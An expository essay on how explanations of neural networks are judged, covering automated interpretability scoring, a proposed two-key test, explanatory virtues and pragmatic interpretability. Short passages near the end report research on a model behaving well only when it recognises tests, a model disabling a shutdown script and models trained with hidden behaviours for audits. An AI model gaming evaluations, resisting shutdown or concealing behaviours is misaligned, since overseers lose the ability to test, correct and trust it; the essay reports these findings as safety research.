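The chess study suggests that an explanation can give an audience more than its current vocabulary can express. If Schut and colleagues had described AlphaZero's plans only in familiar terms, they would probably have lost what was new about the plans. Similarly, eighteenth-century physicists got used to Newton's law without anyone simplifying it.

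Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a further reason not to rely on familiar terms. They studied a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. An explanation that used only human chess concepts might therefore describe the early layers fairly well but miss much of what happens later. The result does not show that people could learn whatever the deeper layers encode instead.

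Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people are able to understand the algorithms that networks learn. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true. Allowing for people to be trained makes the principle more plausible, because they need not be able to understand the algorithms now. But it also makes the principle harder to refute, because an optimist can always say that a group that failed to understand an algorithm needed more training.

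Neither Schut and colleagues nor Musicco and colleagues gave the same explanation to experts and beginners. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they expected the new concepts to be just within such players' reach, and they relied on the players' talent for learning from examples without verbal explanation. A beginner who saw the same positions might learn nothing. The study also can't show how much training alone would achieve, because the researchers presented the concepts as chess positions rather than as the numbers inside AlphaZero, and had already removed concepts that another program could not learn.

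How much training is reasonable depends on how often people will use the explanation. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans with the same system could spend a day learning to use a detailed account of it, and could then notice failures that a simple summary leaves out. A patient who will see one result cannot be expected to do the same, so somebody has to simplify the explanation and then check that what the patient concludes from it is still true of the model.

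## When the audience is an AI system

The audience for explanations of neural networks now includes AI systems. A large language model can have millions of features, too many for people to label and check by hand, so researchers use other language models to write and test the labels, a method called automated interpretability.

### Scoring a description without a human reader

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023, in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The method has four steps for each neuron:

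1. Researchers run GPT-2 on many texts and record how active the neuron is on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. They show GPT-4 some of these texts with the activations, and GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. They give GPT-4 the description and some texts without activations, and it predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the description's score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

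A description can score well even if it is too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears four times in 100 tokens, twice after one of those words. A model given the description "the word stop" will predict activity all four times. If we count activity as 1 and inactivity as 0, the score is still 0.70.

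OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Even a high score does not establish what a neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore proposes testing a neuron's causal role separately from testing when it is active.

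*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced scores that take less compute. In detection, the predicting model receives a description, such as "words related to American football positions", and predicts which of five passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain words marked and predicts whether those are the words that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, the median scores were 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. By then, the models' descriptions scored about as well as a person's.

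### Agents that run their own experiments

More recent systems use agents, which are language models that plan and carry out experiments over several steps. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent based on GPT-5 questions a model before and after extra training and proposes what the training was for. A smaller model then grades the proposal against the true purpose.

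Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that revises descriptions of features. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and rewrites the description based on its mistakes. One original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised version added that the feature responds to informal French.

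Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The French example shows that revision can help, but the win rates do not show that it usually does. Comparing the original directly with the final revision would be more informative.

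Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the harder task of working out what the components of six circuits do, using about 14 tool calls per component. Human researchers had already published explanations of these circuits, and GPT-5 compared the agent's descriptions with them. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to write its description in one go.

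Some disagreements may have come from errors in the published explanations. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

### The same description, a different score

An automated score depends partly on which model makes the predictions. The clearest evidence comes from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, in which Chen (2026) gave GPT-4's old descriptions of 400 GPT-2 neurons to two other models. These were Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Chen also compared the two on 49 features, using new passages.

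| What the descriptions are about | Measure | Predicting model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 neurons | Correlation | Jev | 0.197 |
| 400 neurons | Correlation | GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| 400 neurons | Correlation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 |
| 49 features | Correlation | Jev | 0.331 |
| 49 features | Correlation | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 |
| Features described by Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
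| Features described by Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 |
| Features described by Llama 3.1 70B | Detection | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 |
| Features described by Llama 3.1 70B | Detection | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 |

The last four rows come from Paulo and colleagues. Guessing scores about 0.5, so when the smaller model made the predictions from the large model's descriptions, it lost more than a quarter of the large model's advantage over guessing on the fuzzing test. Having the small model write the descriptions and the large one make the predictions lowered the scores by about as much.

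In Chen's comparisons, the descriptions and the passages stayed the same, so the differences must come from the predicting models. In the terms used earlier for human readers, r is fixed and i changes. But it isn't always clear which model reads better. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from judging which passages activated a neuron, rather than which words within them. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on a measure that compares only the order of the activations, though that difference could be chance. GPT-4's lead over Llama could also be chance.

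Every predicting model should be tested on the same passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) kept the predicting model fixed and varied other parts of the procedure. The choice of text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions together affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. A new random sample alone changed which features had the highest correlations. Rewording the descriptions had little effect on correlation scores but a large effect on fuzzing scores. On a scale where 1 means that features keep their scores perfectly, correlation reached 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models studied, and fuzzing reached 0.24 and 0.27.

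### What the predicting model already knows

A model can score well without using the description. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their descriptions. In most passages that activated a feature, the most active word was exactly in the middle. Chen had to reconstruct which words the tests had marked, and then tried answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked. This rule scored 0.979 without using the descriptions, while the language models that read them averaged 0.838.

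This doesn't show that the language models used the same shortcut, and the few passages where the shortcut gives the wrong answer suggest they mostly did not. But their scores on these tests are poor evidence that a description is good, because it is possible to score even higher without the description. Chen also trained a small model to predict activity on such passages. A version trained without any descriptions achieved 83 per cent of the full version's score.

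One way to check whether the predicting model relies on the descriptions is to give it the description of a different feature. On the new passages, where the most active word could be anywhere, this lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models had relied on the descriptions.

Models may also have memorised published results. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the findings about at least one of their six circuits, and could guess others from superficial clues. Chen could not rule out that Jev's training data included OpenAI's neuron activations, which have been public since 2023. The activations for the 49 features are better evidence because Chen computed them for the study. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same described function can replace one another, which requires no published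 answers.

Another problem is that the model that writes a description and the model that reads it may use words in similar ways. Both might use "formal language" to mean legal documents, for instance, while a person would also think of wedding invitations. The description would then score higher with the reading model than it would with people.

To measure this effect, researchers can have two models each write descriptions and make predictions from both sets. If each scores 0.80 with its own descriptions and 0.70 with the other's, familiarity adds 0.10. Paulo and colleagues report half of this comparison, with only Llama 3.1 70B making predictions from both sets. On two tests, it scored 0.76 and 0.74 with its own descriptions, and 0.75 on both with descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores give no sign of a large advantage for its own descriptions. However, Claude's may have been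 better in other ways, which would hide such an advantage. It would therefore help to have Claude make predictions from both sets too.

On the contextual account, shared habits are part of an audience's background, like the jargon that helps physicists understand one another. Unlike prior knowledge of the answer, they are not a flaw in themselves. They mislead only when someone uses one model's score to predict how well a person or a different model will do.

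### Can a machine understand?

De Regt wrote his criteria for scientists. In 2024, Barman, de Regt and colleagues extended the account to machines, arguing that understanding is an ability and should be judged by what a person or machine can do. They conclude that understanding is not a kind of knowledge because, on de Regt's account, it does not require truth, its standards vary with context, and it takes skill as well as facts.

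The philosopher Luciano Floridi denies that language models can understand anything. He argues that they do not reason and that nothing in them resembles the cognitive processes of animal or human brains. On this view, a model that answers every question correctly could still lack understanding because it has the wrong inner states.

Barman and colleagues reply that different mechanisms might produce understanding, and that Floridi's argument gives no reason to think only brain-like ones can. They add that teachers test their students' understanding with exams, not by inspecting their brains.

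This is a good reply to the demand for a brain-like mechanism, but it doesn't make inner workings irrelevant. Exams work for people partly because teachers know roughly how much a student can memorise. A language model may have seen the questions and answers in training. For the network that adds modulo 113, a table of 12,769 answers would predict every output. Barman and colleagues recommend varied questions whose answers are hard to find online, and what-if questions about new interventions would serve this purpose. Evidence about how a model reaches its answers can also help, as long as it is used to judge the ability and isn't treated as a separate requirement.

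CIR is also difficult to apply to a language model because it requires a reader to recognise consequences without exact calculation. Researchers need to know whether the model works out each answer from the description step by step. The exact arithmetic it performs with its own weights to produce each word doesn't count as calculating with the description, any more than the activity of a physicist's neurons does. The model's written output may not show whether it calculated, since Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing down any working. Researchers can at least stop the model from running code, and ask questions that have short qualitative answers but would take very long calculations.

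Some researchers already design explanations for machines. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent statistical models whose printed descriptions other AI systems could use. They scored each description by the share of questions GPT-4o could answer from the text alone, such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 on questions the agents had not seen. TabPFN, the most accurate of the existing methods they tested, scored 0.17. One of the new models scored 0.71 and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN.

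GPT-4o sometimes failed to use information in the description. In one example, it could calculate a prediction from a simple equation but could not work backwards from a result to the input. So an AI audience, like a human one, can have a complete description and still be unable to use it to answer some questions. AI agents that used the new models also did 8 to 73 per cent better on a data analysis test judged by GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues used these tests in place of experiments with people, so their results do not show whether people would find the new descriptions easier or harder to use.

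### Passing understanding on to a student

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, offer two conditions, either of which would show that a machine has gained scientific understanding. The first closely follows CIT1 but also requires the machine to use the consequences in a new context. The second requires that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

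Their test is based on the second condition. A machine passes if a referee can't tell its explanations from those of its human student. Questioning the teacher is an important part of the test, because a good textbook can also pass on understanding, but no one can ask it to explain a case it doesn't cover.

Failing the test is weak evidence that an AI system lacks understanding, because, as Barman and colleagues point out, a teacher may understand a subject and still have a student who learns badly. Krenn and colleagues nevertheless expect that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. This would make the ability to explain something necessary for understanding it, not just sufficient, and de Regt's account gives no reason to add that requirement. For example, a physicist may understand quantum field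 theory without being able to explain it to a ten-year-old.

Krenn and colleagues also mention that the student and referee could in principle be machines. One AI system could then pass its understanding on to another, with a third as referee, and no person would have learned anything. Choosing the student therefore also means choosing the audience. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were human students of a machine, but the researchers who chose the positions also acted as their teachers.

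### A description that no person can use

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have words for. A machine might then be able to use an explanation that people can't. Suppose a language model writes two pages about the network that adds modulo 113, in a notation of its own. Using these pages, without running the network, the model correctly predicts every answer and the result of every intervention that researchers try. Mathematicians study the notation for years but can't use it to answer any of the same questions.

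The correct answers alone would not be impressive, because the model could get them from the sentence "it adds modulo 113". The interventions are what make this a difficult case. If the pages describe how the network computes its answers and never contradict themselves, they meet every requirement of CUP\* except possibly intelligibility. That depends on the audience:

| Audience | Can they use the pages? | Do they understand how the network adds? |
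|---|---|---|
| The language model | Yes | Yes, if understanding is an ability |
| Mathematicians | No | Not from these pages, though they might from the dials |
| A mathematician working with the model | Only by asking the model | Together they do; the mathematician does only if she can answer new questions alone |

The last row is plausible, since Barman and colleagues include people working with AI models among those whose understanding they want to measure. De Regt and Dieks's account can't settle whether the network "is understood" until someone specifies who is supposed to understand it.

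Floridi would change the first verdict to "no" and would probably object to crediting the pair with understanding. He could still agree that the mathematicians do not understand the network from these pages. So people deciding whether to rely on such a description don't first need to settle whether machines can understand.

Engineers can treat the description and the model that reads it as an instrument. They can check its predictions against the network and use it to detect dangerous behaviour, even though none of them can read the description. But they cannot tell from the description where it might stop working, so they depend on tests in the conditions they care about. They should repeat those tests if they replace the predicting model, since a new one may interpret the same description less well. They should not tell a regulator or a patient that people understand the network.

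The engineers could ask the model to translate its pages into English, but the translation would be a new explanation and would need its own tests. The short labels that people already read on circuit diagrams also need to be tested with people, because a high score from GPT-4 is evidence only that GPT-4 can use a label.

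## A test procedure, compared with rival tests

CUP\* defines when people understand a phenomenon but gives no way to test whether they do. The procedure below is a new proposal, not one from de Regt or his co-authors. Its requirements come from CUP\* and CIR, and several of its controls come from published experiments.

1. State the behaviour and its range. For the network that adds modulo 113, the behaviour might be that it adds unseen pairs correctly. The range might cover all 12,769 pairs, plus changes to the five frequencies.
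2. Name the audience, the decision they have to make and the tools they may use. Since CIR excludes exact calculation, they may not use a calculator or run the network.
3. Before anyone sees a result, set the pass marks and write qualitative questions about cases the explanation does not mention. Prepare two answer keys, one with what the explanation implies and one with what the model does. Count the questions on which the explanation implies nothing, because many such gaps mean that it covers little of the behaviour.
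4. Divide the audience at random into three groups. Give one group the explanation, another a plausible false explanation of similar length and style, and the last no explanation.
5. Mark every answer against both keys.
6. Report the results for new inputs and for interventions separately.
7. Repeat the test with every other audience that needs the explanation.

For short, this is the two-key test.

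The key for what the model does is harder to write for a language model than for the addition network, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 30 responses to each prompt. The open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a short program's random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moves by at most 15. Their wrong answer options are edits that the investigator had thought promising, so readers cannot dismiss them at a glance.

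The group with no explanation shows what people can work out from what they already know. The false explanation controls for the effect that any text may have on readers, whatever its content. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had two language models stand in for non-expert readers of forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, the models judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time when they had SHAP scores and performance figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a written explanation. Explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence. A comparison with placebo text showed that this increase came from the presence of text rather than its content.

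### A worked example

Suppose researchers test the formula for the addition network on 30 engineering students who know trigonometry and 30 adults who have forgotten it. Everyone answers the same 20 yes-or-no questions, ten about new sums and ten about interventions, such as removing a frequency. All the results in this example are invented.

The false explanation is the formula for a pizza network, which is about as long and technical as the correct formula. It implies that a score shrinks when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. The correct formula and its accompanying steps imply the right answer to 18 of the 20 questions, while the pizza formula implies the right answer to 12. The correct formula and steps fail on two questions about what the first layer of neurons receives, and later research has cast doubt on that part of the original account.

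| Audience | What they read | Agreed with the explanation | Agreed with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students | Correct formula | 85% | 78% |
| Engineering students | Pizza formula | 85% | 57% |
| Engineering students | Nothing | – | 55% |
| Adults without trigonometry | Correct formula | 55% | 54% |
| Adults without trigonometry | Pizza formula | 55% | 51% |
| Adults without trigonometry | Nothing | – | 50% |

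The students followed both formulas equally well, so the overall difference of 21 points in their agreement with the network comes from the formulas. On new sums they scored 85 per cent with the correct formula and 71 per cent with the pizza formula, a difference of 14 points. On interventions they scored 71 and 43 per cent, a difference of 28 points. Researchers who asked only about new sums would therefore have found a difference of 14 points instead of 21.

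To see how much of the 21 points could be chance, one can start by treating all the answers as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.78 × 0.22/600 + 0.57 × 0.43/600) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side, from 16 to 26 points.

This interval is too narrow because each student's 20 answers are not independent. A student who misreads the formula will get several questions wrong for the same reason, so 20 answers from one student provide less information than 20 answers from different students. In the extreme case, every student gets either all 20 questions right or all 20 wrong. Each group then provides only 30 independent results, and the interval runs from −2 to 44 points. The correlation ρ measures how alike one student's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different students' answers,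 and 1 in the extreme case. With 20 answers per student, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large and the interval is √4.8, or about 2.2, times as wide. It then runs from 10 to 32 points, which still excludes zero.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Both formulas imply the right answer to ten of the 20 questions, so on those the false one helps just as much. If the 20 questions were a random sample from a larger pool, the difference for the whole pool could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Giving each student different questions from a pool of several hundred would therefore improve the experiment more than recruiting extra students. Lukassen and colleagues had a similar problem, because their models judged the same 60 forecasts under several conditions. They used mixed-effects models, a statistical method that separates the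 variation in accuracy between items from the effect of the explanation.

Suppose the researchers had set three pass marks. The explanation had to imply the right answer to at least 17 of the 20 questions, the share of the time readers followed it had to be clearly above 75 per cent, and the gain over the false explanation had to be clearly above zero. The students followed the formula 85 per cent of the time, with an interval of 79 to 91 per cent when ρ is 0.2, and the formula passes for them on all three counts. The adults followed it 55 per cent of the time, with an interval of 46 to 64 per cent. Their gain over the false explanation was 3 points, with an interval of −9 to 15.

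On these questions, the formula gave the engineering students an understanding of how the network adds unseen pairs, but the test found no sign that it gave the adults one. The formula fits the network equally well in both cases, so the researchers should try a different presentation with the adults, such as the dials, before they look for a different account of the network.

### What the criterion leaves to judgement

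De Regt's account doesn't specify any of the three pass marks. Barman and colleagues allow different thresholds in different contexts and admit that choosing one is hard where people don't agree on the criteria. The decision at stake can help set the threshold. If an engineer gains one unit by acting on a correct prediction and loses three by acting on a wrong one, acting brings a gain on average when more than 75 per cent of predictions are right, so the students' 78 per cent is good enough. If the engineer loses four units by acting on a wrong prediction, the threshold rises to 80 per cent and the students' score is too low.

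Neither CIT1 nor CIR specifies which consequences are "characteristic". The formula implies that 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 have the same answer, but so does every other account of addition. A workable rule is to count a consequence as characteristic if a serious rival explanation does not share it. In the example, the two formulas imply different answers to ten questions. On those, the students would agree with the network 71 per cent of the time after reading the correct formula and 29 per cent after reading the pizza formula. The gain is 42 points on these questions and zero on the other ten, so whoever writes the questions has much control over the result. The rule reduces this control, but it also makes the result depend on which rivals people have thought of.

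Fit and usability can also conflict, and scientists in different fields set different priorities. De Regt and colleagues report that chemists generally value a theory's fruitfulness above its accuracy. Engineers who study accidents use a model with a single chain of causes to assign blame, and one with many interacting causes to improve safety.

The two-key test reveals such a choice but does not settle it. Suppose readers follow one explanation correctly 95 per cent of the time and it matches the model on 80 per cent of questions, while they follow another correctly 80 per cent of the time and it matches the model on 95 per cent. Readers of either will agree with the model about 77 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone using the less faithful explanation makes the same mistakes, whereas most mistakes with the more faithful one are individual misreadings, which a team can often correct by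 comparing answers. This gives a team, but not a patient reading alone, a reason to choose the more faithful explanation.

The last difficulty is that CIR is only a sufficient condition, so people who fail may still be able to use the explanation in some other way. How strongly a failure counts as evidence that someone can't use the explanation depends on how many capable people would pass. Suppose half of an audience can use an explanation, and only they can pass. If 90 per cent of the capable people pass, someone who fails has a 9 per cent chance of being capable. If only 30 per cent of them pass, because the rest rely on algebra, that chance rises to 41 per cent. Researchers can check whether people failed for this reason by letting them try again with pencil, paper and a calculator. If the adults in the example then succeeded, their earlier failure would show that they need to calculate,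 and it would be wrong to call the formula unintelligible to them.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) developed their alternative in response to a disagreement about small networks much like the one that adds modulo 113. Two teams had given contradictory explanations of what appeared to be the same network, and both explanations seemed valid. *Evaluating Explanations* argues that researchers should prefer the explanation with more explanatory virtues, which it defines as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. De Regt's intelligibility, by contrast, makes a theory easier to use but need not make it more likely to be true.

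An explanation must first be valid, which means that it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare valid explanations on about a dozen virtues, which they take from several philosophical traditions and define mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data used to construct it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data its creators did not yet have. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time.

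They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They take the last from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes when Persephone visits Hades and her mother grieves. Someone could replace any of these characters and keep all the predictions. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, and changing the tilt changes the predictions.

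Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose an explanation gives each of 100 observed results a probability of 0.9. Its log accuracy is 100 × log₂ 0.9, or about −15.2 bits. Adding an exception raises each probability to 0.95 and the log accuracy to about −7.4 bits, a gain of 7.8 bits. If stating the exception takes 10 bits, the total gets worse. If it takes 5 bits, the total improves, and the original explanation was not hard to vary. The formula thus penalises amendments by their length, including the backup mechanism that someone might add to rescue Haiku's story about carrying the 1.

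Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade methods of interpretability. They rate circuits highly for accuracy and testability, but poorly for fruitfulness and connecting different phenomena. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation allows a proof of higher accuracy with less computation. In 2025, nobody knew how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

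This approach lets researchers compare explanations without recruiting anyone to read them, but the results depend on how they measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures (the number of things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to state it and the length of the shortest program that produces it) and accept that these can rank explanations differently. None of them measures how easy an explanation is to use. The formula for modular addition is shorter than a description of five dials with 113 marks each, yet the adults in the example could not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure length relative to a background theory, which could include what an audience already knows, but their grading scheme has no step for checking whether the audience can use the explanation.

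### The simplest explanation that is faithful enough

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) reduces the choice between explanations to two measures, faithfulness and complexity. The user decides how faithful an explanation must be, then takes the least complex one that meets this threshold.

The approach is called compositional because it must be possible to work out what the whole network does from explanations of its parts and how they fit together. To test faithfulness, one tries to reconstruct what each part does from its explanation. The reconstruction must match what the real part does, within a tolerance the user sets. "This part is a mathematical function" is true of every part but fails the test, because nobody could reconstruct anything from it. The comparison can cover ordinary inputs, inputs from a particular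 task, or interventions.

Complexity is the number of bits a description takes. Some bits describe the structure, which is the diagram and the operation of each part. The rest describe the interpretation, which connects the parts to concepts the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues call the structural complexity objective and the interpretive complexity subjective. Splitting a network into simpler parts usually reduces the structural complexity, but the new parts may be harder for people to interpret. The split is an improvement only if it removes more bits from the structure than it adds to the interpretation.

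Suppose a coarse diagram has a structural cost of 400 bits and a finer one 250 bits. If engineers need 100 bits to interpret the coarse diagram and 180 for the finer one, the totals are 500 and 430, so the finer diagram is better for them. If doctors need 200 and 400 bits, their totals are 600 and 650, so they should get the coarse diagram. Applied in full, the rule agrees with de Regt that the best explanation depends on the audience.

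Half of the rule is much easier to apply, because a computer can reduce the structural cost automatically, whereas the interpretation cost depends on people. Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on structure and hope that the regularities a network exploits are often ones that people can understand. They say their proofs do not depend on this. But if people cannot understand the regularities in some network, a program could keep shortening the description while people found it harder and harder to use. The two-key test could check for this by showing whether people follow the shorter description less often.

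### Judging explanations by practical tasks

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a real goal, such as detecting deception in future models.

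The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how closely a small number of features could reproduce a model's activations, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was largely false. The features did help people discover unexpected things inside models, including a hidden goal. The team concluded that the method was useful but did not justify so much of the field's effort.

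*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example of success from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Nanda points out that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. He leads the DeepMind team and was also first author of the 2023 study of modular addition, one of the best-known attempts at complete reverse-engineering.

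Sometimes the task doesn't require looking inside the model. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions to finish its work and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation is also good by the two-key test, since it is easy to follow and correctly implied what changing the prompt would do.

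The team recognises that people can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score in a test and still miss every more careful lie. The team also accepts that some important discoveries may come from curiosity, with no task in mind. One reader of the post asked how Newton or Darwin could have planned the practical effects of a theory that did not yet exist. The team replied that curious researchers should still regularly check their ideas against something measurable. This can simply be a prediction that might turn out false, a definition broad enough to make the two-key test a proxy task too.

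Practical tests need controls too. *Pando* (2026) warns that an evaluation without them can reward plausible stories that do not help anyone predict a model's behaviour, and can credit an interpretability tool with information that people could have got by asking the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests first measuring how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that add something. Its reanalysis of a study on judging the sentiment of reviews found that most of the explanations offered little beyond what participants could supply themselves. Running this analysis before the study would have predicted that the explanations would not help.

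In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigates models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Black-box tools, which don't use the model's internals, were the most successful. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained in one way, but made little difference on models trained in another.

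Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three kinds of tool that had helped in such audits also helped an AI agent predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and models trained to answer questions about activations. None of them improved the agent's predictions, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever how they were connected. When a language model searched the natural language autoencoders' output for an explicit statement that one caused the other, it found one for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

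So a tool can help people find a problem without helping them predict what would change it. The comparison is imperfect because the audits used behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, while Karvonen and colleagues used behaviours that had arisen naturally. Some of the difference in results may come from the models rather than the task.

### Three explanations under four tests

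The tests agree about an explanation that is accurate, short, easy to follow and useful. They can disagree about explanations that lack one of these qualities. Suppose researchers have three such explanations:

- a correct circuit for some behaviour of a language model, with 50,000 connections
- Haiku's story that it adds by carrying the 1
- the label "insecure code" on a feature, which engineers use to decide which of a model's programs to check for faults

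| Explanation | Two-key test | Explanatory virtues | Compositional approach | Practical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge correct circuit | Fits the model, but fails for human readers | Valid but not good | Acceptable if nothing simpler is faithful enough | Passes if software can use it |
| "It carries the 1" | Fails under intervention | Not valid | Fails if someone checks the parts | Passes for teaching addition, probably fails for finding errors |
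| "Insecure code" | Fails for why the model writes such code, may pass for when the feature is active | At most part of an explanation | Incomplete and probably too vague | Passes |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a more extreme version of the huge circuit, a complete record of the calculations a network performs on an input, which they call the straightforward explanation. They accept that it is valid, accurate and consistent, but reject it as a good explanation because it is extremely complex. They add that it is easy to vary, since a small change to one weight usually makes no difference, and that it offers no new predictions. The last objection applies to a record of past calculations, but not to a circuit that researchers can run on new inputs, which could be very fruitful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own definition.

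The two-key test gives a similar result for people but can give a different one for other audiences. The circuit passes for an AI system that can answer the questions from it without simply running it. Under the compositional approach, the circuit only has to be the least complex explanation above the chosen threshold, so it could be the best available even if nobody can read it. An engineer may accept an unreadable circuit if a program can use it to find and disable a dangerous behaviour.

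Haiku's story could pass all four tests if people checked only sums the model gets right. It fails the two-key test once the questions include interventions that separate carrying from the two parallel paths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it invalid because no carried 1 exists in the computation, but researchers need evidence from inside the model to know that. It fails the compositional test only if someone compares its steps with the model's parts. The practical verdict depends on the task. The story helps a pupil learn addition, but that doesn't show that it explains how Haiku adds. Predicting which sums Haiku will get wrong would test the story better.

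The tests disagree most about the label. Suppose engineers find faults in 40 of 100 programs for which the feature is active, and in 10 of 100 programs chosen at random. The label is then clearly useful to them. But it doesn't imply whether the model would still have written a fault if the user had not mentioned a deadline. It therefore fails the two-key test because it is incomplete, not because it is wrong. It may pass if the researchers instead ask when the feature is active, which is a reasonable but different question.

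Ayonrinde and Jaburi would give the label some credit, because they count usefulness on a later task as a kind of fruitfulness. Their grading scheme gives a middle mark to an account of one part of a network if it can contribute to a full causal explanation. Gauderis and colleagues would object that the label leaves the rest of the network unexplained, and that two words are probably too few to reconstruct how strongly the feature responds to a given program. An engineer who only wants to know where to look can ignore all of these objections, but stopping the model from writing insecure code requires knowing what would change its behaviour. The findings of Karvonen and colleagues give a reason not to rely for that purpose on labels that have proved useful for finding faults.
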